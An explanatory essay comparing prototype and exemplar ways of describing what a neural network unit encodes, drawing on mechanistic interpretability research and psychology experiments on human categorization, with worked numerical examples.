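# Prototype and exemplar accounts of what a neural network feature encodes

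## Units, features and what it means to describe one

Prototype and exemplar accounts are two ways of describing what a small part of an artificial neural network responds to. A prototype account describes the part by one ideal input that stands for everything it responds to, while an exemplar account describes it by a varied set of actual inputs. Both names come from psychology, where they refer to rival models of how people store categories such as "bird". A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in those steps until the outputs are good enough, so even the network's makers have no account of what its parts do.

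Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the insides of neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Prototypes and exemplars are candidates for the description. But researchers have to choose the parts before describing them, and there are several kinds to choose from.

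### Neurons, directions and dictionary features

The most obvious part is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity:

f(x) = ReLU(w · x + b)

Here w · x is the weighted sum and b is the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The result is the neuron's activation. A large positive weight means that the corresponding input pushes the activation up, and a negative bias sets a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed for the activation to be above 0.

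Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has a separate activation at every token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that later layers take as input. A neuron therefore has an input side, the weights that determine when it is active, and an output side, the vector it adds when active.

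Many recent models use a more elaborate neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth curve. Its activation can be negative as well as positive. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons of this kind in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A full description of such a neuron may therefore have to cover its strongest negative responses too.

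In networks that process images, each neuron usually has a copy at every position in the picture. The set of copies is called a channel, and researchers often combine its responses into one number.

A direction is a more general kind of part. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction is a fixed vector v in that space, and the product v · h measures how far the layer's activations h point along it. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Other directions can matter just as much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites one that researchers have used to steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on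 image networks, reported that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

Researchers can also train a second network to find directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, whereas the middle layer of a sparse autoencoder is wider than the layer under study. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a small language model with 512 neurons in the relevant layer. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where each dᵢ is a direction in a learned dictionary and fᵢ(x) is the amount of it present. The formula for each amount is much like a neuron's, fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), with learned weights uᵢ and a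 learned bias cᵢ. Training penalizes the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the amounts, and the second penalty keeps most of the amounts at 0 for any one input. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and focused mostly on one with 4,096. A dictionary larger than the layer makes sense if the network represents more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition.

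The word "unit" covers neurons, channels, directions and dictionary entries, all of which respond to an input with one number. "Feature" is harder to define. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: individual neurons, linear directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the components of circuits (the subnetworks behind a particular behaviour). Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Sharkey and colleagues concede that satisfying formal definitions remain elusive. It is clearest to use "unit" for whatever produces the number and "feature" for whatever someone takes the unit to represent. This leaves open whether a given unit represents one feature, several, or nothing that a person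 would recognize.

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one of several explanations for it. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. The observation itself is now disputed. In the informal research essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its most famous examples.

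### The bridge unit, an invented example

This example uses an invented unit in a language model, with invented scores. The unit's score on a sentence is its highest activation anywhere in that sentence. The unit scores 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6 on six sentences about bridges over rivers, such as "The lorries crossed the Severn by the old bridge". It scores 5, 5 and 4 on three sentences about the card game bridge, such as "After dinner the four of them played bridge", and 0 on every other sentence in a test collection. In the nine bridge sentences, the activation peaks just before the word "bridge".

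Someone who asks what this unit encodes may be asking any of three things. The first is which inputs activate it. We can answer that by running the network and recording the results, and for this collection the answer is the nine sentences. That answer is limited to the collection, so if no sentence in it is about a dental bridge, the scores don't show how the unit responds to one. The choice of collection has misled researchers. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which people assigned very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

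They may instead want to know what the network has stored, and the nine scores cannot settle that. Suppose that the unit is a neuron with two inputs, each of which is 1 at full strength. In one possible network, x₁ registers bridges over rivers and x₂ registers card games, and the activation is

ReLU(9x₁ + 5x₂).

A clear river sentence then scores 9 and a clear card sentence 5, with weaker inputs accounting for the lower scores. In another possible network, x₁ registers that "bridge", in any meaning, is a likely next word, x₂ registers that the text is about rivers, and the activation is

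ReLU(9x₁ + 4x₂ − 4).

The river sentence again scores 9 + 4 − 4 = 9 and the card sentence 9 − 4 = 5. A sentence about a river with no bridge in it scores 4 − 4 = 0. Nobody could tell the two networks apart on the test collection, but the first combines two topics and the second combines a word with a topic. A sentence about a dental bridge would distinguish them, since it scores 0 in the first network and 5 in the second.

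The same problem arises in real networks. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences in nine language models. Neuron activations were more similar when two sentences used the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, than when they expressed the same meaning in different words. They conclude that many neurons that seem to combine two concepts in fact encode a word form. A deeper question is whether networks consist of features at all or whether features are a convenient description that people apply afterwards. Bricken and colleagues take no position on this, although they think it significant that similar features appear in separately trained models.

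Finally, they may want the description that best helps a person predict or control the network, which depends on the person and the job. A moderator who wants to find conversations about card games needs to know that the bridge unit's scores of 4 and 5 come from cards and its higher scores from rivers. An engineer who wants the model to stop writing the word "bridge" cares much more about how the unit affects the output. Neither necessarily needs the weights, even though they are the most exact record of what the network has stored. An accurate description of what is stored could also be unusable because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may rely on concepts for which people have no words. Sharkey and colleagues judge a description by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. This tests usefulness, and a description can pass without being the whole truth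 about what is inside the network.

### Four descriptions of the same unit

The maximal input is the input that gives a unit its highest possible activation. To find it for an image network, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* defends this procedure as a way to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Suppose a similar search over text, applied to the bridge unit, ends at a vivid passage about a river crossing. The description of the unit is then "river crossings", which matches the six sentences that activate it most strongly and leads a reader to expect an activation of 0 on the three about cards.

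A list of examples would instead show the sentences with their scores. Sharkey and colleagues note that some researchers call such lists "exemplar representations". A long enough list shows both topics here, but the top six sentences are all about rivers, so someone who read only those would come away with the same idea as someone who had read the maximal input. The reader also has to decide what the sentences have in common and whether a tenth sentence would belong with them.

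Sorting the nine sentences into two clusters does some of that work in advance. The reader then gets two short labels, "bridges over rivers, average score 7.5; the card game, average score 4.7", in place of nine sentences. Researchers have begun to split real neurons in a similar way. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron from a small Gemma language model that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and divides it into 19 subunits with narrower patterns. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by the computational role they play rather than by the topic of the text, and call each group a mode.

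One can also describe the unit by what it does. Suppose that each point of activation adds 0.2 to the score the model gives the word "bridge" before it converts scores into probabilities. An activation of 9 then adds 1.8, which multiplies the odds of "bridge" as the next word by about six, and an activation of 5 adds 1, which multiplies them by a little under three. The description "makes the word 'bridge' more likely" covers both rivers and cards, but a person who had only this description could not say which sentences activate the unit. In a real neuron, descriptions of what activates it and what it does can differ widely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.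 A language model's description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

The bridge unit counts as polysemantic if we describe it by its inputs, because it responds to two unrelated topics, but not if we describe it by its effect, because it does only one thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, finds five criteria in use for calling a unit monosemantic: a coherent set of activating inputs, reliable detection of one concept, a short description in words, a single causal role, and resistance to being split further. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Tigges and colleagues add that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that researchers can see only once they know what the responses are for.

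The dispute is about what a description of a unit should consist of. On the prototype view, it should be the maximal input, which isolates what the unit responds to most. On the exemplar view, it should be a varied set of real inputs that activate the unit at several strengths, because these are the inputs the unit receives in practice. A third group of researchers would give a unit one description for each distinct group of responses, and the effects view describes a unit by how it changes the network's later computation and output. These views can be combined. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer a description that covers both the causes and the consequences of a unit's activation, and Bricken and colleagues ask that the two be consistent with each other.

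## Prototypes and exemplars in experiments on human categories

Psychologists developed prototype and exemplar models to explain how people learn categories that nobody can define. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of games. Card games, board games and ball games resemble one another in many ways, but no obvious property belongs to all of them and to nothing else. Someone who has learned such a category must have stored something other than a definition. Prototype theorists think people store a summary of the category's members, roughly their average. Exemplar theorists think people remember individual members and sort a new object by comparing it with them.

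### Patterns that nobody had seen

The best-known early evidence for prototypes comes from *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). Posner and Keele drew a few dot patterns as prototypes and made distorted copies of each by shifting the dots. Participants first learned from feedback which copies belonged together, without seeing the prototypes. They then sorted a mixture of old copies, new copies and the prototypes.

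*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) summarizes the results of this experiment and later ones like it. People sorted the unseen prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the copies they had trained on, and they did better on both than on other new patterns. When several days passed between training and test, they forgot more about the old copies than about the prototypes. A natural explanation is that people average the copies as they learn and remember the average longer than any one copy.

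Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, point out that Posner and Keele already thought people needed to store more than a category's average, such as how much its members vary. For example, watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between a typical watermelon and a typical basketball is more likely to be a watermelon. Someone who had stored only the two averages could not work this out.

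Someone who remembered only the copies, and never formed a prototype, could also do well on the unseen prototype. It lies in the middle of its copies, so it closely resembles more of them than another new pattern does. Hintzman confirmed this in 1986 with computer simulations in which a memory containing only separate traces of the training items behaved as if it had abstracted a prototype.

### Typical and untypical members

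Some members of everyday categories also seem more typical than others. Most people consider a car a better example of a vehicle than an elevator. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members.

Rosch and Mervis took 20 members of each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Other people had already rated how well each member fitted their idea of the category. Four hundred students then listed attributes, with a minute and a half for each item, until every item had 20 lists. Two judges removed clear mistakes and filled in obvious omissions. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. If 12 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, "has wheels"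 adds 12 to the score of each vehicle that has them.

The rank correlation between these scores and the typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people still feel sure a category has a common core because they think of its best examples first. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0. In a second experiment, which used pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

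These results rule out a simple definition as the basis of such categories, but they can't show what people store, because the score is consistent with both prototypes and exemplars. Rosch and Mervis did not offer the results as a model of the mental process. To calculate an item's score, we count the members that have each of its attributes and add up the counts. We get the same total if we count the attributes each member shares with the item and add those up. The score is therefore the item's summed similarity to all the members, which an exemplar theorist would calculate. It is also 20 times the item's overlap with the category's average, in which "has wheels" has the value 12/20, and a prototype theorist would calculate that overlap. When similarity is a plain count of shared attributes, the two theories therefore make the same predictions about typicality. Robert Nosofsky, who developed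 the most widely used exemplar model, has applied summed similarity to typicality ratings in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*.

### The two models as formulas

The theories come apart when similarity falls off steeply with distance. Both models treat an object as a point in a space whose axes are its attributes, and both can use the same rule for how similar two points are:

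similarity = exp(−c · d)

Here d is the distance between the points and c sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. With c = 1, two points have a similarity of 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.02 at distance 4.

The prototype model compares a new object x with the mean of each category, m_A and m_B:

P(A) = exp(−c · d(x, m_A)) / [exp(−c · d(x, m_A)) + exp(−c · d(x, m_B))]

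The exemplar model, in the form that Nosofsky named the generalized context model, compares x with every stored member and adds up the similarities:

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B), where S_A = Σ exp(−c · d(x, a)) over all members a of A

and S_B is the same sum over the members of B. Fuller versions of both models let some attributes count for more than others in the distance.

Suppose that objects differ only in size and that c = 1. Category A has members of sizes 1, 2, 8 and 9, and category B has members of sizes 4.5 and 5.5. Both categories have a mean size of 5, so every object is equally close to both means, and the prototype model gives A a probability of 0.5 whatever the object's size. In the exemplar model, a new object of size 5 has an S_A of 2 exp(−3) + 2 exp(−4), or about 0.14, and an S_B of 2 exp(−0.5), or about 1.21, so the probability of A is about 0.10. For an object of size 8.5,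 the exemplar model gives A a probability of about 0.95.

Few categories have a hole in the middle, and with more ordinary ones the prototype and exemplar models can make the same predictions. If A's members have sizes 1, 2 and 3 and B's have sizes 7, 8 and 9, both models give an object of size 4 a probability of 0.88 of belonging to A. They agree exactly for every size from 3 to 7, because the three similarities to a category's members add up to about 4.09 times the similarity to its mean, and this factor cancels in the division. Testing objects in this range therefore can't show which model is right.

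### The comparison of items 4 and 7

Medin and Schaffer designed a set of categories for which the models make different predictions. In their context theory, which Nosofsky later generalized, each attribute on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is s for every attribute, two items that differ on three attributes have a similarity of s³. This is the exponential rule in another form, with s = exp(−c) and d equal to the number of mismatches. Because the numbers are multiplied, a single large difference can outweigh many resemblances. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which nobody takes for a person even though it looks like one in almost every respect.

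Their second experiment used cards showing geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each attribute had two values, written as 1 and 0. Participants learned to assign five cards to category A, where 1s were more common, and four to category B, where 0s were more common. Psychologists call this the 5-4 structure. The prototype of A has the most common value of each attribute, which gives 1111. In B, 0 is more common for colour, size and number, but form is evenly split. Psychologists usually take 0000 as the prototype of B. In the table, a card's near neighbours are the other training cards that differ from it in only one attribute, and the errors are the average number per participant during training.

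| Item | Category | Attributes | Matches with own prototype | Near neighbours in own category | Near neighbours in other category | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 1110 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 7 | A | 1010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 15 | A | 1011 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 13 | A | 1101 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | A | 0111 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 12 | B | 1100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | B | 0110 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 |
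| 14 | B | 0001 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | B | 0000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 |

The decisive comparison is between items 4 and 7, which differ only in form. Item 4 has the form typical of category A, and item 7 does not. The prototype model therefore predicts that item 4 will be at least as easy to learn as item 7, however much weight a participant gives to each attribute. If all four attributes count equally, item 7 is equally far from both prototypes, and the model gives it a 0.5 probability of being placed in category A. Any model that adds up the evidence from separate attributes also predicts that item 4 will be at least as easy to learn as item 7.

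The exemplar model classifies item 7 more accurately than item 4. Item 7's similarities to the members of A, including its own stored copy, add up to 1 + 2s + 2s³, and its similarities to the members of B add up to 3s² + s³. For item 4, the sums are 1 + s + 3s² for A and 2s + s³ + s⁴ for B. With s = 0.16, close to the values that Medin and Schaffer fitted to their data, the model classifies item 7 correctly with probability 0.94 and item 4 with probability 0.79.

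The 32 participants made fewer errors on item 7 than on the item it was compared with (3.3 against 4.9), and the difference was statistically reliable. They made at least 4.5 errors on every item with a near neighbour in the other category, and at most 3.9 on every item without one. People seem to have confused particular cards with one another, which would be hard to explain if they had learned only an average.

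The evidence was weaker elsewhere in the same paper. In the test after training, participants still did slightly better on item 7, but the difference was not reliable. Across all 16 possible cards, the exemplar model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the test results, compared with 0.79 for a model that adds up attributes and also allows for memory of individual cards. A third experiment used the same design with drawings of faces. The difference in errors was reliable only among the 14 participants who mastered the task, all of whom also responded faster to item 7.

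Medin and Schaffer could also account for the two findings that had seemed to require prototypes. An unseen prototype is easy to classify because it usually has more close neighbours among the training items than any other new pattern. They treated forgetting as a blurring of the stored items, which raises s. In one calculation, raising s from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced accuracy more for an old item than for a new one, although both had started at around 90%. The old item had depended on a match with its own stored copy, and blurring made that match less distinctive. This doesn't show that people lack prototypes. Medin and Schaffer did not deny that people have information about whole categories, but argued that they don't use it in these tasks.

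### The prototype side's reply

Many later experiments that favoured exemplar models used the same nine items. Smith and Minda replied in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000) by reanalysing 30 data sets from eight articles. They argued that the 5-4 structure pushes people to memorize, because nine items are few enough to learn by heart and the categories are so badly structured that there is little else to learn. Zubek and Kuncheva note that in one of these experiments, only 36 of the 96 participants managed a single error-free run in 32 attempts. People who memorize such categories may not learn about birds or furniture in the same way.

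Smith and Minda also explained why exemplar models had fitted the data better. People are more accurate on trained items than on new ones. An exemplar model reproduces this automatically because an old item has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy, whereas a pure prototype model has no way to recognize old items. Other models fitted equally well when Smith and Minda gave them a way to do so. An exemplar process simpler than the one in the models was also enough to explain the data, and an important result that exemplar theory predicts did not appear in the 30 data sets taken together.

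These objections weaken the case for exemplar theory more than they support prototypes, because a prototype model that needs a separate memory for individual items already assumes that people store some of them. The remaining question is how much people rely on each kind of memory, and this may change as they learn. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) returns to a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda in which participants repeatedly sorted 14 items with six attributes each. The prototype model described their choices better for the first five blocks of trials, and the exemplar model did so later. This is consistent with people starting with a rough impression of each category and gradually memorizing the items that don't fit it.

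### One reference point or many

Brain imaging has not settled the choice between prototype and exemplar accounts either. Zubek and Kuncheva describe a study by Iordan and colleagues (2016), who recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of typical and atypical objects. Typical objects produced activity patterns similar to those for other members of their category and unlike those for other categories, as one would expect if the brain represented a central tendency. But in one region, the least typical objects produced the most consistent patterns. Zubek and Kuncheva argue that this supports models that keep both typical and atypical members, although activity during viewing is only indirect evidence of what a person has stored.

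Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, came to a similar view from research on memory. They considered whether people apply experience to new situations by combining their experiences into a summary, or by keeping separate memories and comparing them when needed. They concluded that both accounts are probably right, perhaps under different conditions or on different scales. There is evidence that the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering individual events, can merge overlapping experiences into one memory, while in some models it keeps events apart and retrieves several at once. They also warned against inferring the mechanism from behaviour, because a correct judgment about a new object could come from an old summary, from separate memories, or from a summary that the person forms only when asked.

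The two models are easy to combine because, as Zubek and Kuncheva put it, they differ formally only in how many points represent a category. The prototype model uses one point, the exemplar model uses one per member, and a model could use any number in between. In the size example, we could replace category A's four members with two points, one at 1.5 for the small objects and one at 8.5 for the large ones, and represent category B by its mean of 5. An object of size 5 then has a probability of about 0.06 of belonging to A, which is much closer to the exemplar model's 0.10 than to the prototype model's 0.5.

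Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, describe the same continuum in statistical terms. Classifying an object requires knowing how likely each category is to produce it. A prototype model represents a category as a distribution of a fixed shape, such as a bell curve, and estimates its centre. An exemplar model builds the distribution from the category's members, without a fixed overall shape. A mixture model represents it as the sum of several bell curves. They trained a network to learn 500 prototypes from 60,000 unlabelled images of handwritten digits. Many of the prototypes looked like blurred digits, and the network placed images of the same digit closer together than a network without prototypes did. They found that the benefit of prototypes depends on how complicated the boundaries between categories are.

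Which examples are kept matters as well as how many. Zubek and Kuncheva compare two computer science methods for shrinking a large collection of labelled examples. Hart's method (1968) keeps an example if the ones already chosen would misclassify it, and tends to retain cases near the border between categories. Wilson's method (1972) discards an example if its neighbours belong to a different category, which removes the border cases and leaves the typical ones.

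### What decides which attributes count

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Murphy and Medin argued that similarity alone can't explain what makes a category coherent. The objection applies to both models, including the context theory Medin had devised seven years earlier. Any two things have countless attributes in common. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than ten tonnes and both fall when dropped, but nobody puts them in the same category. How similar two things are depends on which attributes we count and how we weight them, and neither model explains that choice.

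Their alternative is that people group things using background knowledge about how the world works. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, we may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, not because the guest resembles an average drunk person or other drunk people we have seen jump into pools. Later experiments by Lance Rips and Frank Keil support this view. People insist that an animal with the parents and DNA of a bird is a bird even when it looks nothing like one.

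The objection applies most directly to the laboratory experiments. Medin and Schaffer's participants never had to work out that colour, form, size and number mattered, because nothing else about the shapes varied. Flannagan (1986) made the related complaint that research on how people learn categories had largely ignored what they expect before they see any examples. Modellers can use background knowledge to set the weights of the attributes and leave the formulas unchanged, but then much of the explanation lies in the weights. Storing more examples doesn't solve this problem for exemplar theories, because a person who remembers every member of a category still has to know which resemblances to look for.

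### Fitting the models to networks

Researchers have also asked whether artificial neural networks sort objects by prototype or by exemplar. Jagadish and colleagues trained a small transformer on thousands of sorting tasks written by Claude 2, a language model from 2023. One task was to tell healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. The researchers then gave the network the task from Smith and Minda's 1998 experiment with its weights fixed, so it could learn the new categories only from examples earlier in the sequence. They fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to its choices, as Smith and Minda had done with people's choices.

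The exemplar model described the network's choices better than the prototype model did from the second block of trials onwards, and its advantage grew. People had needed five blocks to reach that point. When Jagadish and colleagues gave Claude 2 itself the task, its choices were entirely exemplar-like after the second block. A third network had the same design as the first but was trained on artificial tasks in which a straight line separated the categories. The prototype and exemplar models described its choices about equally well. The contrast between the two small networks suggests that the exemplar-like behaviour came from the training tasks, not the network's design.

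One reason to expect such behaviour in this setting is that a transformer that learns from examples in its input still has them available when it classifies the next item, so it can compare the new item with each of them. Someone recognizing a bird in a photograph years after learning what birds are doesn't have the original examples in view. Jagadish and colleagues also examined only the network's choices, not its units, so their evidence is much like what a psychologist gets from a human participant.

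In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday objects and recorded the activation vector from which it predicted each object's name. They then used the vectors to sort the objects into categories such as animals and food. A prototype method put 90.64% of the objects in the category people had already assigned them to, and an exemplar method did about as well.

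Xu and colleagues conclude that the activations support categorization under both prototype and exemplar theories. The result can't show which theory describes the network better, because the vectors formed fairly compact clusters, for which the two theories make nearly the same predictions. The researchers also did the sorting themselves, so a high score shows that the activations contain information about the categories, but not that the network uses averages or stored members to access it.

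### From categories to units

A psychological prototype and a unit's maximal input are both single inputs that stand for many, but the prototype is an average and the maximal input is an extreme. Suppose that a unit's activation is ReLU(5 − x), where x is the size of an object on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the unit is shown objects of sizes 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Only the first three activate it. Their average size is 2, which gives an activation of 3. The maximal input has size 0, which is smaller than any of the objects shown, and gives an activation of 5. Posner and Keele found that people can accurately classify the average of the examples they have seen. That finding gives no reason to expect an extreme to represent a unit well, so researchers who search for maximal inputs by optimization have to justify them on other grounds.

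The word "exemplar" also means something different in psychology, where exemplar accounts claim that people store members of a category in memory and consult them when they meet something new. Listing the inputs that activate a unit doesn't imply that the network stores them. A unit computes its activation from its current input, weights and bias, without looking up past inputs. The list is evidence that researchers gather to describe the unit. Even if psychologists proved that people store every bird they see, that would not show that a list of activating inputs is the best description of a unit.

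Murphy and Medin's objection does apply to such lists, because people read them. The six sentences that activate the bridge unit most strongly share a topic, a word, and perhaps a grammatical construction and a typical length. A reader can't tell from the sentences alone which of these the unit responds to, and so relies on background knowledge about how texts usually differ. The network may distinguish texts in other ways.

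The method of testing the models carries over best. Medin and Schaffer made progress by finding two items on which the theories disagreed and measuring those. Descriptions of a unit should be tested the same way. Suppose one description of the bridge unit is "river crossings" and the other is a list that includes card games. To separate them, we need a new sentence about a game of bridge rather than sentences about rivers, because the first description leads us to expect an activation of 0 for it and the second an activation of about 5. Smith and Minda noted that exemplar models had an advantage on items they had already stored. A list of examples will likewise do well on its own entries, so the sentence has to be new.

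The researcher's task is easier than the psychologist's in one respect, because a researcher can measure a unit's exact activation on any input, while a psychologist has to work from a person's choices. But the inputs that distinguish two descriptions may be as unusual as the 5-4 category structure. If only one in a million sentences a model processes is about card games, a description that omits them will rarely mislead someone predicting the unit's activation on ordinary text, but it will always mislead a moderator looking for card games.

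## The case for a single maximal input

The psychology of categories does not support the use of extreme inputs, so defenders of the maximal input rely on the argument that optimization separates the causes of a response from whatever merely accompanies them. This search for the input that maximizes the response is called activation maximization.

### How the search works

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method because they saw problems with the obvious alternative, which is to look up the images in a dataset that activate a unit most. Someone then has to decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and often only part of each image is responsible for the activation. Erhan and colleagues also saw no need to limit the search to images that happened to be in the dataset. They looked for

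x* = arg max h(x), subject to |x| = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, and |x| is the length of the image x, treated as a vector of pixel values. If the length weren't fixed at ρ, the search could often raise the activation indefinitely just by increasing the image's contrast.

The computer starts with an image of random noise and calculates the gradient, which lists how much the activation would change if each pixel value rose slightly. It then moves the image a small step along the gradient, rescales the image to the required length, and repeats these steps until the activation hardly increases. Training a network uses much the same arithmetic but adjusts the weights instead of the images.

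Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation could easily have had many separate peaks. Each pattern also activated mainly the unit it came from. Both results suggest that one image can describe a unit fairly well. But with patches 20 pixels wide, the searches no longer converged on a single maximum, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because the images were so simple.

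### Why the first results look like noise

On networks trained on full-sized photographs, the plain method produces images full of fine, meaningless texture that still activate the unit strongly. One reason is that a colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large effect. If the gradient for each number has size 0.01 and the search shifts each number by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the activation rises by about 15, although nobody would notice the change. Adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same sensitivity.

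Another reason is the design of image networks. Many layers apply a small filter at regular intervals and skip the positions in between. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so the gradient tends to be larger at the pixels it covers twice. Repeated steps then produce a checkerboard pattern in the image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider this an important part of the explanation but admit they do not fully understand the patterns.

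Most of the method's history between 2009 and 2017 consists of attempts to suppress this noise, which researchers call regularization. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several techniques to get more recognizable images. Olah and colleagues sort the techniques into three families:

- Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. This removes noise, but it also weakens genuine edges.
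- Others shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid then gains little.
- The strongest train another network to generate realistic images and search only among its outputs. The results are the most lifelike, but it can be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps to make their own images. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also represented the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of as pixels, which leaves the maxima where they are but changes which one the search reaches and how quickly. The activation kept rising when they ran the search for much longer. A published feature visualization is therefore a strongly activating image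 that the search reached in a set number of steps, under restrictions the researchers chose, and not strictly the maximal input.

The method has changed little since. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied a similar version, with 1,000 steps, to three conventional image networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Some of the units they studied each give the network's score for a class of object, so their meaning is known in advance. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple", although the transformer's images were more diffuse. The method thus recovers roughly the right answer where researchers can check it, but they cannot check it this way for units in the middle of a network.

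### Separating causes from their companions

Suppose a unit in an image network computes ReLU(5x₁), where x₁ measures how clearly the image shows a dog's eye. A second variable, x₂, measures how clearly it shows the rest of the dog's face. In photographs, x₁ and x₂ nearly always rise and fall together, so the unit's top-activating examples are all dogs' faces. Those examples fit "responds to dogs' faces" as well as "responds to dogs' eyes", and more photographs won't show which is right unless some contain the eye without the rest of the face, or the reverse.

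Activation maximization can separate the eye (x₁) from the face (x₂). The gradient is 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so each step strengthens the eye and leaves the face unchanged. Rescaling the image to a fixed length after each step then shrinks the face a little, until the image has eyes and no face. The search tests the unit by changing its input, whereas a list of photographs only records how the unit responded.

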